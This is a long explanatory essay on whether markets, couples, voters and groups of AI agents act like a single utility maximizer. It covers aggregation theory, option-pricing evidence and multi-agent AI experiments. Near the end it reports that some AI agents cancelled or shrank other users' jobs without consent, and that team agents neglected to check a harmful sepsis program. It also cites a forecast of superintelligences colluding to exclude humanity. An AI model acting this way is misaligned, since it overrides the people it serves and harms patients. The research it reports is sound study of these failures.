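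For a given distribution of wealth, this market's demand matches that of a single trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and holds the average belief. But if Alice inherits $100 before the first day, the price of a rain ticket rises from 60 to 70 cents, although nobody has learned anything about the weather. As in D1 and D2, the market's behavior depends on who is rich, and wealth can change for reasons unrelated to how accurate the traders' beliefs are.

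The result also depends on how much people bet. Many gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which has the same effect as moving their beliefs partway toward the market price. When all 100 simulated traders bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging long after the event's observed frequency had settled. The price roughly tracked an average of outcomes that gave each round 4% less weight than the one after it.

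### When accurate traders end up with all the wealth

Suppose it rains on 70% of days. Each rainy day doubles the ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's, because she gave rain twice the probability that he did. Each dry day divides the ratio by three. After ten days, seven of them rainy, the ratio has grown by a factor of 2⁷/3³, or about 4.7. After fifty days with the same proportion of rain, it has grown by a factor of about 2,400, and Bob is nearly broke.

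The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that this result doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. In an efficient allocation, Alice's weight on any date is her starting weight, times the probability she gave to everything that has happened, times her discount for the time that has passed. If Bob's weight shrinks toward zero relative to hers, his consumption also shrinks toward zero, provided that the economy's total consumption stays within fixed limits. Who survives in the long run therefore depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk.

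A trader with better forecasts can lose to a more patient one. Suppose Alice forecasts better than Bob but spends a fifth of her wealth each day, while he spends only a twentieth of his. Over ten days, her better forecasts alone would multiply the ratio of her wealth to his by 4.7. With spending included, the ratio is multiplied by 4.7 × (0.80/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.85, so Bob gains on her.

Blume and Easley's result requires complete markets, in which people can bet on every event. Without them, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and traders with accurate beliefs may not win out. Selection can also be very slow. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a trader who says 70% needs about 2,900 rounds on average to double their wealth relative to one who says 69%.

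Where selection works, it can make a market behave more like a single maximizer without anyone signing a contract, because the people who disagree run out of money. But it doesn't remove differences in taste. If Alice and Bob were equally accurate and patient, they could want different amounts of peppers and mushrooms forever without either driving the other out.

### Different discount rates

Impatient traders can trade with patient ones, consuming more now in exchange for less later. They can't do this with something they have to share. Suppose David and John own a cheese that they must eat together. It will be worth 10 to each if they eat it in year 10, or 12 if they eat it in year 11. David values each year 0.9 times as much as the one before, and John 0.5 times as much. David would always wait the extra year, because 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, which is more than 10, and John never would, because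 12 × 0.5 = 6, which is less.

If they maximize the average of their utilities, they plan today to wait:

- Year 10: 10 × ½(0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) = 1.75
- Year 11: 12 × ½(0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹) = 1.89

John discounts so heavily that a meal on either date is worth almost nothing to him now, so the average follows David's preference. But when year 10 arrives and they take the average again, eating the cheese at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 12 × ½(0.9 + 0.5) = 8.4. They change their plan, although neither man's preferences have changed. If they don't foresee this, an outsider could charge them a fee now to move the meal to year 11 and another fee in year 10 to move it back.

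Jackson and Yariv proved in 2015 that when members discount the future at different constant rates, no weighted sum of their utilities gives choices that are consistent over time unless all the weight goes to one member.

David and John could avoid changing their plan by keeping their original weights and continuing to discount from the beginning. By year 10 David would have 99.7% of the weight, and they would wait as planned. This resembles the robot's shifting weights, except that David gains influence through patience rather than prediction. However, a new pair with the same tastes facing the same choice in year 10 would eat the cheese at once. To predict what a group like this will do, we would need to know when it was founded as well as what its members want.

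If each man has a veto, John blocks any move to the later date and David blocks any move to the earlier one. They never pay to change their plan, but only because as a pair they have a preferential gap between the two dates.

### Averaging beliefs without betting

A committee may need a single set of probabilities without making its members bet. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that averaging the members' probabilities, the obvious method, can conflict with Bayes' rule when they learn something new. In the paper's version of the duel, there are three possibilities: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a superior weapon. Both men then learn that the second has no such weapon. The table gives their probabilities for the three possibilities in that order, rounded to two decimal places.

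| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| Geometric average | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |

If a group starts with the ordinary average of the men's beliefs, the news should raise its probability that the first man is stronger to 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. Averaging the men's new beliefs gives only 0.72. Before the news, a group that averages both times would pay 83 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first man is stronger, with a refund if the second man has the weapon. After the news, it would sell the ticket back for 72 cents. Whoever sold it the ticket makes 11 cents if the news comes and loses nothing if it doesn't.

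To take the geometric average of its members' beliefs, a group multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes a root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The group gets the same answer whether it averages before or after the members update on news. Dietrich proves that when there are more than two possible states, a group can update by Bayes' rule, respect unanimity among members with identical beliefs, and meet a continuity condition only by combining geometric averages of beliefs with weighted sums of utilities.

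A betting market can take an ordinary average and still update correctly because bets shift wealth, and therefore weight, toward the members who gave the news a higher probability. The first gentleman gave it 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3. If they had started with equal wealth and bet on it, the first would now have three-quarters of the money. Weighting their updated probabilities of 0.94 and 0.50 by wealth gives an average of 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires. Dietrich shows that letting the weights depend on members' current beliefs is not enough, but the market's weights also depend on who won the earlier bets.

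### When pooling benefits every member

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) applies the same averages to goals. In its model, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes that describes both what the agent expects and what it favors. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A member benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher when the group's distribution determines the outcome than when its own does.

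With only two possible outcomes, two different members can't both benefit. The geometric average of their distributions, which the paper calls logarithmic pooling, always falls between the two, and a member benefits only if its own favorite becomes more likely. The more confident member therefore loses if they have the same favorite, and both lose if their favorites differ.

With three outcomes, both can benefit. Suppose two diners choose among pizza, soup and salad:

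| | Pizza | Soup | Salad | First diner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diner | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Second diner | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | |
| Geometric average | 0.934 | 0.033 | 0.033 | −0.34 |
| Ordinary average | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.055 | −0.48 |

By symmetry, the second diner's results are the same. The geometric average helps because each diner has a strong dislike that the other doesn't share, so soup and salad both become unlikely and pizza becomes more likely. The ordinary average leaves soup and salad more likely than the geometric average does. Lee and colleagues prove that the ordinary average can never help one member without harming another. For some groups, though, no choice of weights lets a geometric average benefit every member.

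This benefit differs from a trader's gain. Alice gains from a swap when she prefers her new goods to her old ones, however likely she thought the swap was. The diner has nothing to exchange, and its benefit is measured against choosing a meal at random from its own distribution. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would order pizza every time, for a utility of −0.12. It would do better alone than in the group, so the theorem doesn't show that utility maximizers have a reason to merge.

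## Experiments and data on human markets and groups

Alice and Bob's market cannot be exploited, and no single utility function fits its choices. Researchers need different tests for these two properties in real markets and groups. They look for riskless profits to see whether someone can exploit a market, and for choices that no single maximizer would make to see whether it has a utility function.

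### Can anyone drain a real market?

Under the law of one price, identical things must have the same price. When it fails, someone may be able to buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and keep the difference.

A well-known failure involved the American technology companies 3Com and Palm. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its subsidiary that made pocket computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. At the end of the first day, a Palm share cost $95.06, so 1.5 Palm shares cost about $143. But a 3Com share cost only $81.81, even though its owner would receive about 1.5 Palm shares and keep a stake in the rest of 3Com.

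People who bought Palm directly were passing up an almost certain gain. A professional could try to profit by buying a 3Com share, borrowing 1.5 Palm shares to sell, and returning them once 3Com distributed its Palm shares. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler found in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) that few could do this, because there were hardly any Palm shares to borrow. The gap lasted for weeks. A price gap can therefore be much larger than the profit an outsider could take from it.

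Price gaps close quickly where selling is easy. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim compared two securities that track the same index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices briefly diverge when one moves before the other. The median opportunity to profit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, and the researchers valued all such opportunities for this pair at about $75 million a year. The proof that no one can drain Alice and Bob's market assumes that preferences stay fixed, but news keeps changing what real traders will pay, so fast traders can profit repeatedly from tiny gaps.

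### Small markets built from measured preferences

According to the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, traders with textbook preferences can produce almost any pattern of total demand. Most laboratory markets can't show whether real people's preferences produce strange patterns, because the experimenters assign the preferences by paying subjects according to a formula. Crockett, Friedman and Oprea (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium*, instead measured 112 people's own preferences and then let them trade.

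The goods were two kinds of token, one that paid out if a coin landed heads and one that paid out if it landed tails, at a dollar for every three tokens. Half the subjects started with 100 heads tokens and half with 76 tails tokens. Each chose how many of each kind to hold at 25 different prices, then chose again at the same 25 prices. A cautious person holds similar numbers of both tokens, while a bold one puts everything into the cheaper kind. Holding more of the more expensive kind is a mistake, because swapping the two numbers gives the same chances for less money. Subjects made this mistake in fewer than 10% of their choices.

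In each of four sessions, the researchers set aside the four most erratic subjects and sorted the rest into groups by how cautious they were. From these groups they formed four markets of 12 people per session, or 16 markets in all. They added up the members' earlier choices to get each market's total demand at every price, without assuming any particular form for the members' utility functions. The predicted price was the one at which people wanted exactly as many heads tokens as existed.

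Such a prediction is useful only if there is one equilibrium and it is stable. Dan and Eve's market has an unstable equilibrium. When mushrooms cost slightly more than the equilibrium price, Dan and Eve together want more mushrooms than exist, so an auctioneer would raise the price further. Crockett and colleagues simulated thousands of markets from their subjects' choices to see how often these conditions failed.

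| Members of the simulated market | No equilibrium, several, or an unstable one |
|---|---|
| Copies of two people | about 40% |
| Copies of two cautious people | almost 60% |
| 12 people picked at random | about 15% |
| All 112 subjects | no problem found |

All 16 of the markets that the researchers actually ran had a single, stable equilibrium. This seems to be because people's oddities differ and so tend to cancel out, as Grandmont had suggested in theory.

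During trading, a computer acted as auctioneer and adjusted the price for up to about 25 rounds. Final prices fell within the predicted range in 10 of the 16 markets, and final holdings in 12. The correlation between predicted and final prices was 0.85.

The researchers had labeled six markets "fragile" in advance because total demand near the equilibrium was so flat that ordinary changes of mind could stop the price from getting there. They estimated the size of these changes by comparing each subject's two answers at the same price. The price missed the predicted range in six markets. Five of these were fragile, and in the sixth the price hovered just below the range. In one fragile market of cautious people, the price started at 1.57 and stuck at about 0.80 without reaching the range. In *Aggregation and convergence in experimental general equilibrium economies*, a working paper on the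 same experiment, Crockett, Friedman and Oprea (2017) estimated that only half of 12-person markets, but most 60-person markets, would have a unique equilibrium that was robust to such changes.

Such good behavior is weak evidence that a market has a utility function over its totals. Alice and Bob's market has none, yet it would also pass the test, because it has a single stable equilibrium from any starting allocation. The experiment also could not have shown subjects contradicting themselves. Two choices by one person contradict each other only if each was affordable when the person made the other, and everyone always started with the same tokens, so the budget lines met only at that starting point.

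The experiment also did not test path dependence. A test would give the same people the same total number of tokens, divided in different ways, and compare how they responded to an outsider's offers. Crockett and colleagues mention earlier experiments that came closer. In markets designed to have several very unequal equilibria, the starting conditions strongly predicted final prices and holdings, and in other markets prices circled without settling. But the researchers had chosen the participants' preferences, so these results show that such outcomes are possible without showing how common they are.

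### One utility function or two in a household

Surveys usually record what a couple buys, not which partner consumes it, but the totals can still show that the couple has no single utility function. If Dan and Eve were married, their joint purchases at the two mushroom prices would show this, because at each price the basket they chose at the other price would have cost less, and they turned it down.

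Showing that a couple does not act as two maximizers who bargain efficiently is harder than ruling out a single maximizer, and takes at least three goods and three sets of prices. Suppose one partner prefers basket B to basket A, and the other prefers C to A. If the couple buys A when it could have afforded B and C together, it has wasted money, because it could have given both partners something they liked better. Couples who bargain efficiently never do this, however they divide the goods.

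Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori used a different test in 1998, based on how demand responds to prices. Suppose we compensate a single maximizer for the purchasing power lost when a price rises. A small rise in the price of peppers then changes the demand for mushrooms by exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of mushrooms changes the demand for peppers. In a couple, a price change may also shift bargaining power, which can break this symmetry. But two people have only one balance of power between them, so the symmetry can break in only one restricted pattern. In Canadian spending surveys, singles fit the symmetric pattern, while couples fit only the restricted one.

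A couple whose balance of power never changed would act as one maximizer, as Alice and Bob's market would if their shares of the wealth were fixed. The Canadian results therefore suggest that prices or incomes shift the balance, which makes these results the closest real parallel to the difference between D1 and D2. But they depend on an assumed formula for demand, and a wrong formula could also make couples appear to break the symmetry.

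In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) avoids such formulas by checking each household's own purchases in three different years. The Dutch data cover clothing, food and drink, and recreation. Of 605 couples, 598 fit an efficient bargain between two people, while 380 of 463 singles fit one utility function. The test for two people allows many more patterns of spending, so this doesn't mean that couples are more coherent than singles. Both tests are also easy to pass when prices barely change. In Russian data on dairy, bread and meat for 2012 to 2014, 319 of 322 couples and 295 of 300 singles passed.

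Hubner mainly asks whether the preferences of single people can explain what couples buy, and in the Dutch data they can't. The Russian and Spanish results vary with the years chosen, and the evidence is also less clear for goods that partners share, such as housing. Living together may change people's tastes, or people who find partners may already have had different tastes. In either case, we can't work out a couple's utility function by taking a weighted sum of single people's utility functions, even with the right weights.

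A family may spend its money efficiently and still waste other resources. In Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives farm separate plots, Christopher Udry found in the 1990s that families used much more labor and manure on the husband's plots than on similar plots where the wife grew the same crop. He estimated that spreading these better would have raised the family's output by about 6%. The family misses a sure gain, though nobody is taking money from it. To get that gain, the husband would have to give up manure now in return for a share of his wife's harvest later, so the couple needs a reliable promise, just as Alice and Bob do.

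### Gaps in the preferences of voters

The tests on singles check only for contradictions between choices. People may also have preferential gaps, and *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) shows how vote totals can reveal them. In the paper's model, a voter gives each candidate a range of utilities, and prefers one candidate only if that candidate's whole range is above the other's. If the ranges overlap, the voter may choose either.

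A single vote total isn't enough to detect gaps in voters' preferences. If a candidate gets 60% of the vote, all of those voters might prefer that candidate, or none might. Detecting gaps requires something that changes votes without changing preferences, such as the order of names on the ballot, which varies between precincts in Ohio. If all voters could rank the candidates, the order would make no difference.

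Beresteanu and Rigotti studied two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court, in which the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties. More than 20% of the people who went to the polls in Lorain County skipped these races. The order of names had a noticeable but small effect on the estimates. Indifferent voters could also follow the order of the names, so the method assumes that exact indifference is too rare to matter. Ruling it out directly would require improving one candidate slightly and checking whether voters then preferred that candidate, as indifferent voters would.

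### Reading a utility function off option prices

Economists try to recover a utility function from the prices of options, such as the right to buy a share index at a fixed level on a fixed date. Suppose someone buys two options, with fixed levels of 99 and 101, and sells two with a fixed level of 100. This package pays $1 if the index ends at 100, and nothing if it ends at 99 or below, or at 101 or above. The package is in effect a bet that the index will end at 100, and its cost is the price of that bet.

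If we ignore interest, the pricing kernel is the price of a ticket divided by the probability of its outcome. It measures how much the market values an extra dollar in that outcome. *Pricing Kernel Puzzles* (2025) explains that a positive kernel exists if the law of one price holds and the market cannot be exploited through arbitrage. The kernel's shape gives information about the utility function. A cautious investor who owned the whole market would be richer after a rise and would value an extra dollar less, so the kernel should fall steadily as the market rises.

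The following made-up prices break that rule:

| | Market falls | Stays level | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a ticket that pays $1 | $0.28 | $0.40 | $0.32 |
| How often this happened in the past | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Kernel based on the past | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| What investors now expect | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Kernel based on expectations | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The full set of tickets costs exactly $1, so nobody can make a riskless profit by buying or selling it. But the pricing kernel estimated from past data is U-shaped. An extra dollar seems to be worth more after the market rises than when it stays level, which would make the investor eager to gamble between those two outcomes.

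Two studies published in 2000 found something similar in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Yacine Aït-Sahalia and Andrew Lo found that the market's apparent caution varied greatly with the level of the index. Jens Jackwerth found that after the 1987 crash, this apparent caution was negative at some index levels. *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle*, which credits Jackwerth with first documenting the problem, says that these prices make investors look "as if they are risk seeking". In a later survey, Horatio Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth document the puzzle in several other markets.

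One possible explanation, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that investors think a rise is more likely than it was in the past. The same prices then imply an ordinary cautious investor. Disagreement among investors can also produce these prices. Suppose Kelly bettors bet only with one another on the three outcomes. Half the money belongs to pessimists, who give the outcomes chances of 46%, 40% and 14%, and half belongs to optimists, who give them 10%, 40% and 50%. The prices will match those in the table, even though every bettor is cautious.

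A pricing kernel that fell steadily also wouldn't show that the market maximizes a single utility function. Prices under wealth distributions D1 and D2 each fit some maximizer, but not the same one. Researchers who pool many years of option prices also pool many distributions of wealth, and the prices don't show how wealth was distributed at any given time.

### Is the pricing kernel puzzle real?

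Much of the dispute is about how to estimate the probabilities. Option prices reflect what investors expect, but the early studies estimated probabilities from past returns. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth (2016), in *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle in Forward Looking Data*, used only forward-looking information and still generally found a U shape in S&P 500 options, though the evidence was weaker over longer horizons.

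Other methods make the puzzle disappear. *Option market trading activity and the estimation of the pricing kernel* (Barone-Adesi, Fusari and colleagues, 2020) combined past returns with option data to estimate the probabilities, and found a steadily falling kernel in data from 2002 to 2015. But this method uses option prices to help estimate the beliefs that are supposed to explain those prices. *Pricing Kernel (Non)Monotonicity and conditional information* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed for forward-looking information and also obtained a shape that appears to fit the theory.

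The results also depend on the options' horizon. Li and Ou (2025), in *Illuminating the Pricing Kernels*, studied S&P 500 options lasting from one month to a year. For short horizons, the kernel was mostly W-shaped, and people who bought options that pay only after a rise lost money on average. For long horizons, such buyers gained on average, as expected if payoffs in good times are worth less to investors. The puzzle therefore seems mainly confined to short-term options, and the kernel's exact shape is still in dispute.

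Even a genuine U shape would rule out only a cautious investor whose utility depends solely on the level of the market. *A Tale of Two Option Markets* reports that the kernel falls as the market rises, both when volatility (the size of the market's swings) is high and when it is low. The U shape appears only when the two cases are mixed. Similarly, Alice and Bob's market seems inconsistent until we include who owns what in the description of its state.

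Sichert (2023) and a coauthor found that the pricing kernel also becomes steeper when volatility drops, so investors mind a given loss more in calm times. One explanation is that a 5% fall is much worse news in a calm month than in a turbulent one, when such falls are ordinary. No utility function of wealth alone could fit this, because the same loss leaves investors equally rich in both months.

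## Do groups of AI agents act as one maximizer?

Soares and Wentworth disagreed more about future machines than about existing markets. Soares granted that many existing systems pass up sure gains, but he expects that very capable ones will not. If he is right, a world with many advanced AIs might behave much like a world with one.

### Two forecasts

Yudkowsky made a similar prediction in 2022. He wrote that twenty superintelligences with different utility functions would naturally cooperate with each other and exclude humanity, because people can't reason reliably about the code of such machines and so can't join their agreements. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He considered how a world of many AIs might later become a singleton, for example through a treaty.

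In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to remain a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a machine part. The collection could do almost anything, although no service in it would need broad goals of its own. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, cite economists who speculate about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents make bargaining so cheap that self-interested parties can have an agreement tailored to almost any purpose.

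The merger forecast depends on every step of the contract argument. The AIs must each have something close to a utility function, hold similar enough beliefs to agree on terms, and be able to enforce what they sign. In Drexler's forecast, AIs don't meet the first condition. A service that translates a document and stops has no preferences about who owns what, so it has nothing to bargain for.

The forecast of an agent economy assumes self-interested traders and cheap contracts, so it is closer to the merger forecast than it looks. By Wentworth and Lorell's argument, traders will use contracts to fill the gaps in their joint preferences if the contracts cost almost nothing. The economy could then have millions of separate owners and still choose like a single maximizer. It would give weight only to the parties to the contracts, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

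### Do language models have utility functions?

Developers don't write a table of utilities into language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function fits the models' answers anyway. They collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that an option's position would not decide the answer.

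They then gave each event *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), chosen to make this formula match the answers as closely as possible:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Φ turns the difference into a probability. It gives ½ when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows relative to the spreads.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model's preference between each pair of events were random, a quarter of sets of three events would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The utilities fitted to larger models also predicted their answers better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than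 60% of the time.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how confidently and consistently a model chose, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate a preferential gap. In the same test, the woman with the piano and the albums would pick the piano half the time, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. But she would always take either item with a dollar over the same item without it. The formula can't fit all these choices. If the spread for either item is large enough to keep the choice between the piano and the albums about even despite the extra dollar, the formula predicts that she will often turn down a free dollar on that item. If both spreads are small, it predicts that a dollar will decide her choice between the piano and the albums. A bad fit like this would reveal a gap, but only in a list with many near-copies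 of the same outcome, and 500 assorted events probably contain few.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) provides better material for such a test. It arranges outcomes into 146 ladders, each ranking seven versions of one outcome by whatever makes it worth choosing. If a model has a preference gap between two outcomes, it should often stay undecided even after one of them improves by one rung.

One result in *Utility Engineering* also counts against treating large models as consistent maximizers. When the researchers offered $1,000 now or a different sum later, larger models' answers more closely fit a hyperbolic curve, which divides a payment *n* months away by 1 + *kn*. If *k* is 0.1, a model prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 next month, which is worth only $982 to it. A year in advance, it values the same two payments at $455 and $470, so it prefers the later one. An agent that acted on this curve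 would change its plan as the date approached, as David and John did with their cheese, and an outsider could charge it for each change.

Stated preferences may also have little effect on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) keeps a model's task fixed and changes only the consequence of success, which is an event the model ranks either high or low. Judges rate the work without knowing the consequence. The paper reports a gap between measured utilities and behavior. It also describes earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The coherence argument is about how a system uses resources, so questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence for it.

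Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, perhaps because companies train them on overlapping data. Agents that ranked every state of the world the same way would have nothing to bargain over, but agents can share tastes without sharing that ranking. Two traders who both love peppers each want the peppers for themselves, and an agent that works for a customer is supposed to pursue that customer's interests, whatever preferences it would state as its own.

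### When a group counts as one agent

Even if the members have utility functions, we need a way to tell whether the group does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call a group a collective agent when treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts its behavior. The members need not share intentions or know that they belong to a group. The test works roughly as follows:

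1. Build a detailed causal model of the group. It includes each member's decisions and also the strategy that produces them, which may respond to other members' strategies.
2. Build a simpler model in which one decision-maker replaces several members.
3. Specify how states of the detailed model, and changes to the strategies and other rules in it, translate into the simpler model.
4. Check that the simpler model predicts the right result after each of these changes, as well as when nothing changes.
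5. Check that the single decision-maker always does what is best according to some utility function.

Step 4 matters most because many utility functions can fit a group's behavior in one fixed situation. Any system maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so a non-trivial agent must also change its behavior when its circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member's strategy stays the same whatever happens around it.

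The paper's main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest, and each score is the critic's prediction of the reward that action will bring. Suppose pressing the left button earns 1 point and pressing the right button earns 3. The critic learns these numbers, and the actor presses right. If we cut the reward for pressing right to zero, the critic's scores change and the actor switches to the left button. The actor's goal is a high score and the critic's is accuracy, but together they behave as a single agent whose goal is reward. The paper proves this for systems that make a single decision.

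The second example brings back voting rules. Five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens between them each vote on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes at level *q* and the world total is *Q*, a citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The researchers reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, and compared their errors with those from assuming that nothing would change.

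| Voting rule | Error from assuming no change | Error from treating each country as one agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | 9% higher |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the level with the highest total of stated utilities, and charges voters for the loss their votes impose on others, so that they do best by stating their utilities honestly. The sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form as each one, so a country with this rule is a maximizer. The remaining error presumably comes from the estimation. The median rule picks the median of the citizens' favorite levels, which gives a good approximation. Under the last rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides and maximizes their own utility function, but nobody can know in advance who that citizen will be.

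A group can pass this test more easily than it can satisfy the coherence argument, because the test allows a country's utility function to change when something inside the country changes. Similarly, we could treat Alice and Bob's market as an agent whose utility function depends on Alice's share of the wealth. That function would predict the market's responses to small offers in both D1 and D2. But according to the coherence argument, the market should have one utility function that stays the same when wealth moves from Alice to Bob.

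### Teams that share a goal

Agents with identical goals shouldn't need contracts. If every member ranks outcomes the same way, nobody has a reason to veto an improvement, and the group can adopt the shared ranking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested such teams, made up of copies of a single model from the AI company Anthropic.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of these patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because the budget covered only 14 treatments, while catching 95% of cases took at least 27 and cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between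 safety and lower costs.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's program. The difference was about 35 points with two somewhat weaker models and 5 points or less with the weakest two. In a second task, which involved keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models.

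It isn't clear that these teams missed a joint gain. Treating fewer people misses more cases but saves money, and the results lay close to a single line from safe and expensive to risky and cheap. A team could therefore resemble a maximizer that gives safety less weight than a single copy of the same model would, so knowing the model's utility function would not be enough to predict what a team of its copies will do.

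Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was harming patients and try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Letting the agents chat or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what a safe system must do. The teams needed someone responsible for the whole program rather than a contract or side payment, because their members had no conflict to settle.

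Agents can perform worse as a group because they are alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same evidence each decided where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers showed each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number.

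The numbers hardly changed how often agents chose each option overall, but they did change how the choices were distributed within each group. Nine Sol groups completed all eight jobs when their agents had different numbers, and none did when the agents shared a number. Soares expects agents that reason alike to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best plan is for both to act the same way. Here the agents needed to do different things, and because all nine reasoned identically, they had no way to decide who should do which job.

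### Agents that work for different people

Conflicts of interest appear when each agent has its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can send messages. It used 77 scenarios involving four kinds of shared resource. The table shows how close two Anthropic models came to the best possible result for three of the four kinds. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the person who lost that slot got another.

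| | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Fully booked clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, agents ordered food or booked travel together, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did.

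A coordinator can raise the total value of completed work by sacrificing one user's job for another's, which the first user would veto. So the gap in the first two rows comes partly from such trade-offs between users and partly from waste. Larger teams working from the computing budget did worse mainly because they used more of it on work they never finished. Many of their agents also did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

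Some agents got around the veto rule by canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Agents built on models from OpenAI and Alibaba did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can get closer to maximizing a total by overriding the members who would lose, as in Samuelson's society that redistributes income.

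Other failures had little to do with conflicting interests. In the food and travel bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with and without a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it.

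These agents could talk, and in some travel bookings they could shift part of the price from one traveler to another, but they couldn't make binding promises. The most successful fixes gave them authority or procedures instead. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Claude teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, detailed booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above a coordinator without those instructions. Operators may therefore be able to make groups of agents act more like one maximizer without waiting for them to achieve this through bargaining.

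### What happens when agents can sign contracts

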